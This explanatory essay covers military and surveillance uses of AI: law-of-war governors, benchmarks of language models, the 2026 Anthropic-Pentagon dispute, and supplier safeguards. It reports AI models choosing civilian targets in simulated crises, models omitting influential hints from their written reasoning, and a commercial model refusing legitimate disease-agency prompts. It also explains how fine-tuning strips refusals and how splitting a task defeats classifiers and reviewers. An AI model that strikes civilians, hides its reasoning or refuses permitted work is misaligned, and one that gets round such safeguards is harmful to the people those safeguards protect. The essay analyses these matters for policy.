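The distance to bystanders can also be measured. In the governor's hypothetical weapon data, a Hellfire missile endangers noncombatants within 20 feet (about six metres). The ambulance is outside that radius, but a medic who has walked over to the wounded is inside it. Whether the attack may go ahead then depends on N, which an officer presumably chose with a working carrier full of troops in mind. Destroying a wreck is worth less, though it may still be worth something if the enemy could repair it by morning. A sensor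 can detect that the carrier has stopped, but someone has to decide how much that reduces the value of destroying it, and whether the attack still justifies the risk to the medic.

The surrender is harder to handle. Additional Protocol I protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The governor is designed to reclassify a surrendered or wounded target as a noncombatant and signal friendly forces to take a prisoner. The paper does not explain how the robot would recognise surrender, and neither of its two scenarios includes one. Software could detect raised arms or a white cloth. But the man with the shirt might be surrendering or directing the ambulance crew, and if he leans back into the carrier he could be reaching for bandages or a rifle. A soldier would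 judge this from context and might get it wrong.

Armies could agree on a surrender signal for weapons to detect, so that recognising surrender would depend less on judgement. Ukraine has published instructions for Russian soldiers who want to surrender to a drone, although a human operator monitors the drone. A signal helps only those who know it and can still perform it, and an army that expects fake surrenders may set the software to require strong evidence.

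Even with perfect recognition, a programmer would have to choose an answer to a disputed legal question before launch. The carrier remains a military object after its crew gives up. The Protocol's rule on proportionality mentions harm to civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether harm to wounded soldiers and military medics also counts. The ICRC holds that it does, while the Pentagon has taken a narrower view in its law of war manual.

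### Sharkey's and Asaro's objections, and Arkin's replies

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued that the law does not define a civilian in a form a computer could use. The Protocol roughly defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, and applying that definition depends on common sense and knowledge of the situation. He also argued that no sensor measures whether harm is excessive.

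Arkin replied that robots should hold fire when in doubt. He also proposed using them only for narrow missions alongside soldiers, and expected them to be least suitable where fighters live among civilians. In an interview with Weng, he said that fairly simple logic is enough because the rules are "so explicit in many cases".

That seems right for the cemetery and the hospital, but holding fire in doubt works only if the software registers the doubt. In the ambulance case, it correctly identifies a troop carrier with 97 per cent confidence, but it does not assess the man with the shirt.

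Peter Asaro objects that the drafters of the law of war wrote for people who can interpret a rule and see when it does not fit a case, so a machine that executes the rule has not done what the law requires. Arkin answers that a robot need not work out morality for itself, because people have already agreed on the laws of war and the machine only has to stay within them. They disagree about whether compliance requires judgement or only the right result, and better engineering would not settle that.

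*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, argues that talk of "thresholds" and "acceptable risk" can hide the fact that the decision is about a moral line. One argument for explicit thresholds is that soldiers already apply them without writing them down, while an officer who has to enter a threshold of 0.90 or 0.80 leaves a record that a court could examine.

But engineers also make some of these decisions. Someone on Arkin's team decided that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark and set the distance that counts as "near". In *Collaboration without over reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) accept that humanitarian law should shape the design of military AI systems, but warn that states may come to rely too heavily on industry to make these systems lawful.

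Arkin did not think the technology was ready. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they could meet the standard he had set, but he opposed a permanent ban.

### Writing the law into code

Recent work has returned to Arkin's idea with better tools. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the example of a robot armed with a taser. People can write legal rules directly as code, which is rigorous, but few are fluent in both law and logic. A language model can translate the rules much faster, but its translations are unsafe unless other software checks them. The paper recommends combining both methods and leaving people to adjudicate.

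*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which a drone tests each manoeuvre against the clauses of its mission plan and blocks any that fall outside them, with or without a radio link. A registry would record the exact version of the software that lawyers reviewed and could revoke permission after an unauthorised change, which would help with munitions that engineers keep retraining. The drone applies only the judgement the commander wrote down beforehand, although the paper presents the system as applying the commander's judgement to every engagement. One example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and the paper leaves lethal weapons for later work.

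### Language models and the law of war

A language model might handle cases that nobody wrote a clause for, and current models know the rules fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin et al., 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and the best scored 95.4 per cent. One sample question describes an attack expected to kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions, so a model can answer correctly without saying whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

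Models also tend to refuse openly unlawful requests. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 prompts requesting unlawful help, such as advice on targeting civilians. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most models refused more than 90 per cent and the best more than 98 per cent, and calls this ability encouraging but fragile. These refusals come from safeguards that companies build into commercial models. They guard against openly unlawful orders, which are a different danger from lawful-sounding orders that lead to unlawful strikes.

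The results are worse when the model has to plan the operation itself. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three commercial models from 2024 and 2025. All three chose civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on.

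*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. It measured how often each model complied with the law when it had an opportunity to break it. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 92 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5. If a campaign presented ten such opportunities and the chances were independent, a model with a 92 per cent score would comply all ten times in only about 43 per cent of campaigns. The scenarios were chosen to be difficult, so models might comply more often in ordinary conditions.

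Most violations seemed to happen because the model failed to identify a rule that applied. The governor had the same problem with the missing hospital, since a rule cannot block an attack if nothing triggers it. Asking models to reason step by step raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, apparently because they were more likely to mention the legal limits before deciding. When contradictory reports replaced 40 per cent of the information, the quality of Claude's tactical decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models tended to pick one version of events and carry on, which is the opposite of what Arkin wanted a machine to do under uncertainty.

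A munition without a radio link would have to carry a small model on board. The three small models that Li and colleagues tested had much lower compliance rates, between 31 and 38.5 per cent. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to save memory reduced its rate from 31 to 7.5 per cent. A larger model could run on a distant server, but the weapon would then depend on a link that the enemy can jam.

*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) presents a system closer to Arkin's governor. It looks up the relevant rules, has a small language model propose an action, and then has the same model check the proposal under different instructions. The researchers tested it on ten commands at a simulated checkpoint. One command was to send every drone and robot to the east gate, although a rule required at least one at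 each gate. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten, while Qwen-2.5-7B failed every command in three of the five categories, including the one that tested whether it followed the rules. The checkpoint's rules were short and mostly easy to verify, and none of the ten commands required lethal force. The model may also repeat its mistakes when it checks its own proposals.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence on whether one language model could check another. Military lawyers broke the law down into checklists, and five models used them to judge plans in 27 cases that human experts had also judged. With the checklists, the models agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.1 per cent without them. Claude Opus 4.6, using a checklist, agreed with the experts in 25 of the 27 cases and never judged a lawful plan unlawful, so both of its errors must have been unlawful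 plans that it passed. The published percentages imply that the sample contained 14 unlawful plans.

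## Why AI researchers and companies object to unsupervised lethal use and domestic surveillance

Anthropic refuses to let Claude run a weapon that no person supervises, even though Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the law of war more often than any other model that Li and colleagues tested. It also refuses to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. People on both sides call these refusals Anthropic's "red lines". Many researchers at rival companies support both, but the arguments against unsupervised weapons are quite different from those against surveillance.

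### From a contract clause to two lawsuits

The military was already using Claude widely when the dispute began. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Officials used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts had never covered fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

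On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use", according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), a researcher's account of a failed campaign to stop Google from accepting such terms. A supplier that accepts this clause, which some reports word as "all lawful purposes", gives up its own list of forbidden uses and relies on the law to set the limits.

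Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. The Pentagon threatened to drop Claude, to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force the removal of its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei published a refusal the day before the deadline, pointing out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats Claude as essential to it.

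*US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) recounts that Hegseth ordered the designation on the Friday and that the Pentagon quickly signed a deal with OpenAI. Congress created the power to exclude risky suppliers mainly to keep foreign adversaries out of government systems. Hegseth initially claimed that military contractors would have to stop using Claude altogether, but the formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei interpreted it the next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), as applying only where contractors used Claude as a direct part of their work for the department.

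On 9 March Anthropic filed one case in a federal court in California and another in the appeals court in Washington, because the government had relied on two different statutes. The two courts have since reached opposite conclusions.

### Amodei's two claims

Amodei objects to using frontier models to power fully autonomous weapons today because the models are "simply not reliable enough" and the guardrails such weapons would need don't exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but Amodei says the Pentagon did not accept. Amodei does not object to autonomous weapons as such. The February statement calls partly autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and says fully autonomous ones may prove critical too.

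This objection does not apply to most existing autonomous weapons. The Phalanx gun and the Harpy munition each do one narrow job with software written for it, and neither contains a frontier model. Amodei's stated reasons would also no longer support a refusal if a later version of Claude identified targets well enough and somebody built the guardrails. But the statement does not specify how reliable a model would have to be, or whether it would be compared with a trained crew or a higher standard. Anthropic would in effect decide when its own condition had been met, and a general could fairly complain that nobody can plan around an unwritten threshold.

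The statement is harder to classify where Amodei writes that fully autonomous weapons without proper oversight cannot be relied on for the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. Better models might eventually supply this judgement if it means making good decisions, but no improvement in the software would help if it means that a being who understands death must decide whether to kill, as Peter Asaro argues. Amodei probably meant good decision-making, since the rest of the passage is about reliability and guardrails.

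The objection to mass domestic surveillance is that it is incompatible with democratic values, however reliable the AI is. A model that made fewer mistakes would build more accurate profiles of more people, giving the government more power over them. Progress in AI therefore strengthens this objection, even though it weakens Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons.

The surveillance claim is also limited to people in the United States. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so Anthropic's objection would not rule out profiling everyone in Toronto. A government has more power over its own residents than over foreigners, and those residents are the voters who are supposed to hold it to account. That is a reason to worry more about domestic surveillance, but people abroad also have an interest in privacy.

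### Support and disagreement at rival companies

Turner's essay quotes a 2018 pledge signed by 5,218 people, some of them AI researchers. The signatories agreed that a machine should never decide to take a human life, and promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also signed, as did Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist.

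Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, but the company removed that rule in February 2025. Hassabis has since said that the world has become more dangerous, that AI companies need to work with governments, and that the fundamental principle was always that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes. Yet in April it signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose", so it evidently prefers judging each project to ruling out a whole class of them.

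When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, employees elsewhere tried to hold their own companies to the same limits. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI staff asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to allow the two uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). The letter had more than 200 signatures by 27 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026) and nearly 900 by 10 March (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026). More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Dean (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*). Turner, who organised that petition, says about 250 people eventually signed it.

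The title of the open letter refers to a bargaining problem. If only one company refuses, the Pentagon can buy a similar model from another, and the company that refused loses the contract without preventing anything. If all of them refuse, the Pentagon has to compromise or do without the best models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, but OpenAI signed its own agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports that Altman later admitted the timing "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

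Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in early March over the agreement. In a public statement, she accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they received. Her complaint was therefore partly about haste, and someone could share it and still think a carefully negotiated agreement would have been acceptable.

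### The employees' technical arguments

Within hours of Anthropic's lawsuits, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief in the California court in a personal capacity. Jeff Dean was the best known of them. They concluded that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Protect Democracy, whose lawyers filed the brief, quotes this passage in *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026).

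Employees of OpenAI and Google filed again in the appeals court in April, calling the risks of unsupervised lethal use and domestic surveillance "profound" (MLex, *OpenAI, Google employees support Anthropic's AI 'red lines'*, 2026). In June they told the California court that lethal weapons used without human oversight pose several risks (Briseño, *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*, 2026).

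A brief of this kind is a legal argument whose authority comes mainly from its signatories' daily work on the models. Outsiders can check much of what they say against published research.

The signatories warn that models can fail in conditions absent from their training data. The best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley made a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers they tested scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones, though nobody had tried to make the new ones harder. Armies deliberately make targets harder to identify by draping launchers in netting, parking them in barns and building wooden copies. Newer models cope better with unfamiliar images, and people also make more mistakes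 in strange surroundings. The research is a good reason to distrust a high score from a test range, but it does not show how far a current frontier model's score would fall in a particular war.

They also argue that models can be confident when they are wrong. Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that the usual way of scoring models encourages this. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher by always guessing than by expressing uncertainty.

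A weapon needs a very different scoring rule. Let b be the value of a correct attack, c the cost of a wrongful one, and p the probability that the target is what the software takes it to be. If holding fire counts as zero, attacking is worthwhile only when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (b + c)

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, an attack is justified only when p, the probability that it is correct, is above 0.99. But suppose the software is right only 90 per cent of the time when it reports a probability of 0.995. Each of these attacks then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −9, in units of one correct attack. The weapon does far more harm than good despite a sensible threshold, because the reported probability is wrong.

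OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives some evidence that this happens. The model's confidence on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy before OpenAI trained it to be a helpful assistant, but matched noticeably less well afterwards. Engineers can measure and correct such a mismatch, but only with examples like those the weapon will encounter, so unfamiliar conditions remain a problem.

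The signatories also argue that nobody can see how a model reaches its decision. A frontier model computes its output from billions of numbers, and researchers can so far explain only parts of that computation. Asking the model for its reasons may not help. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent.

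The stronger objection to opaque weapons is that their mistakes are hard to explain. If a drone destroys a school bus, investigators may be unable to tell whether the cause was a rare reflection on the windscreen or something about buses in general. The commander then has to ground every drone that runs the same model or accept an unknown risk that the others will do it again. Opacity alone is a weaker objection, because an opaque system may still be accurate and soldiers do not fully know their own motives either.

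The signatories' remaining argument is that human judgement would be lost. If software makes the whole decision, no person is there to notice that the situation has changed, and nobody can undo a killing. This argument relies less on computer science than on the law of war and views about responsibility. The signatories' expertise therefore counts for less here, because someone can know how a language model fails without knowing how often a tired crew would have done better.

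Human judgement also includes the ability to refuse an order. Soldiers ordered to fire on a peaceful crowd may decline, and a government that expects them to decline has a reason not to give the order. The 2018 pledge warned that, by removing the risk and difficulty of killing, autonomous weapons could become instruments of oppression, "especially when linked to surveillance and data systems". On this view, unsupervised lethal use and domestic surveillance pose the same danger, because both would let a government do with software what it now needs many people's cooperation to do.

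### How separate records become a profile

Most phone apps that track location have the user's nominal permission, and some sell the results to data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. In a hypothetical case involving a nurse in Ohio, one broker sells a file showing that an unnamed phone spends its nights at one house and its days at a hospital. Public property records show who owns the house. Another broker sells a list of websites that somebody at that address visited. A face in a public photograph from a rally matches one on the hospital's staff page.

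None of these records reveals much by itself, but together they give the nurse's name, employer, politics and daily route. If the phone also stops at a clinic every second Tuesday and at a journalist's flat one evening, the records suggest that the nurse has a medical condition and may be a source for a news story. Amodei says that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale".

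Removing names from location records gives people little protection. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined 15 months of mobile-phone data on 1.5 million people. They could single out 95 per cent of these people by knowing roughly where each had been at four moments.

Agencies could compile such profiles before frontier models existed, but it took skilled labour. If each profile took an analyst four hours, profiling 330 million Americans would take 1.32 billion hours, or a year's work for 660,000 analysts. If a model could do the same work for ten cents a person, the total would be $33 million. These figures are illustrative, but the model would still be far cheaper if either were off by a factor of ten. For centuries, the cost of paying people to watch others greatly limited surveillance, whatever the law allowed. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000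 full-time employees for a population of some 16 million. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) cites the Stasi in arguing that AI surveillance will chill social progress.

Language models also make more material usable for surveillance. Ordinary databases handle coordinates and dates well, but interpreting a sarcastic post or a rambling voicemail used to take a person. A language model can interpret both, and an official can ask it in plain English which teachers in a county have criticised the governor. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) considers models built for one narrow purpose less dangerous to privacy and civil liberties. A model built to find flaws in a power grid's software, for example, cannot easily be used to identify those teachers.

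The employees' brief adds that such a system would do harm even if no official abused it. People who know that the government can reconstruct what they did all week may stay away from a rally or avoid talking to a journalist. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The study could not rule out every other cause, and reading an encyclopedia matters less than joining a movement. Still, the finding suggests that people may change lawful behaviour merely because someone might be watching.

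### What American law prevents

Several laws restrict government surveillance of Americans. They mostly regulate how an agency obtains information, rather than what it may infer from information it already holds.

| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment to the Constitution | Unreasonable searches, including, since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, demands for long phone-location histories without a warrant | Buying similar data, which agencies have argued needs no warrant |
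| Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 | Phone and internet companies handing customers' records to the government without legal process | Sales by data brokers, which the act mostly does not cover |
| Privacy Act of 1974 | Federal files on how people exercise rights such as free speech | Authorised law enforcement work, among other exceptions |
| Foreign intelligence law | Targeting Americans without a court order | Americans' messages that agencies pick up while targeting foreigners |
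| The Pentagon's intelligence rules | Collecting information on Americans without an authorised mission | Data for sale to the public, which the rules count as publicly available |

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records, because such records reveal so much about a person's life. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant when it bought location data from a broker. The data is equally revealing either way, but on the agency's reading a judge has to approve only if the government compels someone to supply it.

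Civil liberties groups call this the "data broker loophole". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology want Congress to close it by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, but it did not become law. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the two groups told the appeals court that "US law is inadequate to protect Americans from this surveillance", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic challenge to US Defense shows AI's privacy risks, ACLU says* (2026).

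Even with the loophole closed, agencies would still collect Americans' communications while spying on foreigners. When someone in Chicago emails a cousin abroad whom an agency is targeting, the agency collects the Chicago resident's emails too. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that the government does not count these programmes as "mass domestic surveillance", because they do not target Americans. A promise never to conduct mass domestic surveillance could therefore still allow an agency to run a language model over a vast store of Americans' messages.

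Schneier on Security proposes a wider set of remedies, including bans on facial recognition, limits on tracking and on how long anyone may keep data, and rules against the most invasive uses of AI. Limits on keeping data would especially help prevent records from being joined, since a model cannot connect the nurse's rally to a clinic visit if no database still has a record of the visit.

### What a human supervisor could fix

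Having a person in the loop largely answers Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons, and Anthropic accepts weapons that keep one. It does much less to answer the objection to surveillance. An analyst might prevent a wrongful arrest by noticing that the software has confused the nurse with a cousin of the same name, but by then the software has already built the profile, and the nurse and everyone else in the database have lost their privacy.

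Checking surveillance software's results for errors can make the intrusion worse. Suppose 3,000 people in a country of 330 million are planning political violence, and software flags 90 per cent of them and, by mistake, 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It correctly flags 2,700 people and wrongly flags about 330,000, so more than 99 per cent of those flagged are innocent. Human analysts could clear the innocent people, but only by looking further into their private lives.

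A supervisor can do more good before a search than after it. A judge who must approve each investigation can ask why the police suspect this person and refuse if the answer is poor. This check depends on there being a particular suspect, so it cannot work when a program starts by searching everyone. The judge's independence also matters, because an analyst whose superiors want a list of critics is poorly placed to object to compiling one.

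Turner proposed a rule along these lines to Google's management. It would bar the company's AI from turning bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already specific, identified subjects of an investigation. Nobody could open such an analysis solely because of someone's demographic characteristics or political expression, and the AI's output could not be the only reason for looking into a person. The basic protections would apply to people of any nationality, and anyone in the United States would have stronger ones. The rule would still allow research on whole populations and work in conflict zones that helps protect civilians.

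The weak point of such a rule is the word "subject". If investigators may add every contact of a suspect, and each person has 200 contacts, they can go from one name to as many as 40,000 in two steps. The rule would need to limit how people become subjects as well as what the software may do with them.

### The Pentagon's reply, and who should decide

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, and did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides were arguing about uses that nobody had planned. Amodei said in his statement that, as far as Anthropic knew, the exceptions had not held back the military's adoption of its models.

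But both parts of this answer depend on definitions. A commander who launches a munition and has no further contact with it has still been involved, and the Pentagon's directive allows officials to approve such weapons. The government interprets the law as allowing it to buy location data, so calling mass surveillance illegal does not rule it out. Turner warned colleagues at Google that "lawful" would mean whatever the department said it meant, and pointed out that the department had defended the legality of its attacks on boats off Venezuela, which had killed more than 150 people.

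The Pentagon also had a reason to refuse the exceptions even if it never planned to use AI in the ways they prohibited. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials objected to giving a private company so much influence over critical government work. Critics of Anthropic ask why unelected engineers should decide how a democracy defends itself. A general can answer to a president and Congress, whereas Amodei answers to Anthropic's board and investors. A supplier's limit also creates practical problems, because an officer may not know during an operation whether it allows a request.

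Amodei accepts part of this, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A company that declines to sell something isn't deciding what the army does, since the army can buy from someone else or build its own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, took this view at a conference in Paris just before the deadline. Turner recorded him saying that a company's right not to sell its product for a certain purpose, without the threat of economic destruction, seemed like something that ought to be protected.

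That is a stronger argument for Anthropic's freedom to refuse than for relying on refusals to govern military AI. The fewer companies that can build frontier models, the more a refusal by any of them works like a veto. A company can also abandon its limits whenever it likes, as Google did in 2025. In a brief described in Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026), human rights groups instead object that Anthropic's restriction on weapons overlooks the danger to civilians from the semi-autonomous uses it allows.

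The employees defend company limits as a stopgap, calling them a vital safeguard "in the absence of public law" (quoted in Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). This is a good answer to the charge that engineers want to govern, provided that they give way once legislators act. Turner's proposal allowed for this. If Congress passed substantial legislation on either use, Google's chief scientist and a two-thirds or similar majority of an internal review body could retire the company's standard. But the company would still decide whether the law was good enough to replace its rule.

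## Use restrictions or technical safeguards: what an AI supplier can enforce

An AI company that wants to limit how an army uses its models can name the forbidden uses in a contract, or it can accept every lawful use and rely on technical safeguards it maintains. Anthropic insisted on contract clauses. OpenAI says the safeguards in its agreement protect the same limits better. Both companies have used some of each approach. In practice, the approaches differ in whether the supplier would notice a breach and could do anything about it.

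### What the companies agreed

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms were otherwise looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. When the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic remove every restriction, the company gave up most of them but kept these two prohibitions.

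OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the rival agreement. The agreement lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". How much this forbids depends on American rules. Since the Pentagon's directive accepts a human decision before launch, a weapon that picks its own targets after passing senior review might not breach the clause. OpenAI summarises its own red line much more broadly, as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems."

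OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not widen the permitted uses by relaxing its rules. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. A government lawyer could argue that this clause means whatever policy is current, and the directive is overdue for an update.

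The original clause on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. This left a large gap, because the government believes existing law lets it buy location data. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment saying that the system may not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department understands this to rule out tracking people with "commercially acquired" personal information. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

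The amendment imposes by contract a restriction that Congress has so far declined to enact. The word "intentionally" weakens it, because an agency that collects a Chicago resident's emails while spying on the resident's cousin abroad can say that it did not intend to watch anyone in Chicago.

Google and xAI, which makes the Grok models, do not appear to have released their contract clauses. Turner reported that Google's classified April agreement covers "any lawful government purpose". The Pentagon's January order required similar wording from all its AI contractors, so xAI could not have kept selling to the department for long without accepting it. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives at a meeting on 24 February that the department's many other suppliers had never raised concerns like Anthropic's.

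### What the technical layers can do

OpenAI combines four technical and practical layers. The table gives the main limits of each.

| Layer | What it can detect | Who can remove it | On a classified network | If someone splits up the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | A forbidden aim that shows in the request | The supplier, or anyone able to retrain the model | Still works, but the supplier may never hear of a refusal | Each part may look acceptable |
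| Classifiers that screen requests | Suspicious wording or patterns | Whoever runs the servers | Depends on whether they can block or only keep a log | They may catch it if they link the requests |
| Running only on a cloud the supplier controls | Nothing by itself, but the supplier gets records to examine | The customer, by moving to another service | Depends on who may read the records | Parts sent to another supplier stay hidden |
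| Cleared staff | The context of a project | The government, by withdrawing clearance or access | Staff can look but may be unable to tell outsiders | They may recognise the project if they see enough of it |

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and to refuse tasks such as making biological weapons. These restrictions are part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so every copy of the model has them. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) describes the two military limits as built into Claude as well as written into the contract. However, the court record suggests that little was built in. Judge Rita Lin found that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

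Trained refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, perhaps because a disease agency's questions can resemble those of someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem after they heard about it. For classified work, the company adapts the model beforehand. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in a sworn statement that the company fine-tuned Claude Sonnet to match the classified environment.

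Fine-tuning can remove a model's restrictions. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. A customer that holds a model's weights could do something similar without telling the supplier.

A classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and estimates how likely they are to break a rule. On the commercial version of Claude, classifiers can intervene during use. On Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, they only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and a high score does not block anything. This gives some support to OpenAI's complaint that other laboratories have weakened their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI says it will run and update its own classifiers, which would let it verify independently that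 nobody crosses its red lines. In an internal memo, quoted in a news article in the court record, Amodei called the "safety layer" in the OpenAI deal "safety theater".

OpenAI also refuses to install its models on "edge devices", computers in the field such as those aboard a drone. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so running models only in the cloud rules such weapons out. This is right for a munition that has lost its radio link, which nobody could supervise. But a drone with a working link could send pictures to a model in a data centre and get a target back without anyone supervising it. The delay of several seconds would probably not matter if the target were a parked rocket launcher.

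Running a model in the cloud does not guarantee that its supplier can see how it is used. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts.

Staff with security clearances can notice things that software misses, because they can ask an officer what a project is for. OpenAI promises cleared engineers to help the government and cleared safety researchers "in the loop", though this does not mean they approve individual attacks. It has not said how many requests they will read. Suppose users send 100,000 requests a day and ten reviewers each read 500 chosen at random, or 5 per cent in total. If a forbidden project takes 20 requests, the chance that a reviewer reads at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. But the reviewer may see only a request to tidy up a list of coordinates. If someone recognises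 the project, secrecy rules may prevent them from describing it to executives who lack clearance.

Several layers of safeguards are safer than one, but how much safer depends on whether they miss the same forbidden uses. If three layers each miss 10 per cent of forbidden uses, and their misses are independent, one forbidden use in a thousand gets past all three. If the same disguise gets a use past every layer, one in ten gets through. The training, the classifiers and most of what the staff see all depend on the text of the requests, so the true figure could be much closer to one in ten.

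### Why the text of a request does not reveal its purpose

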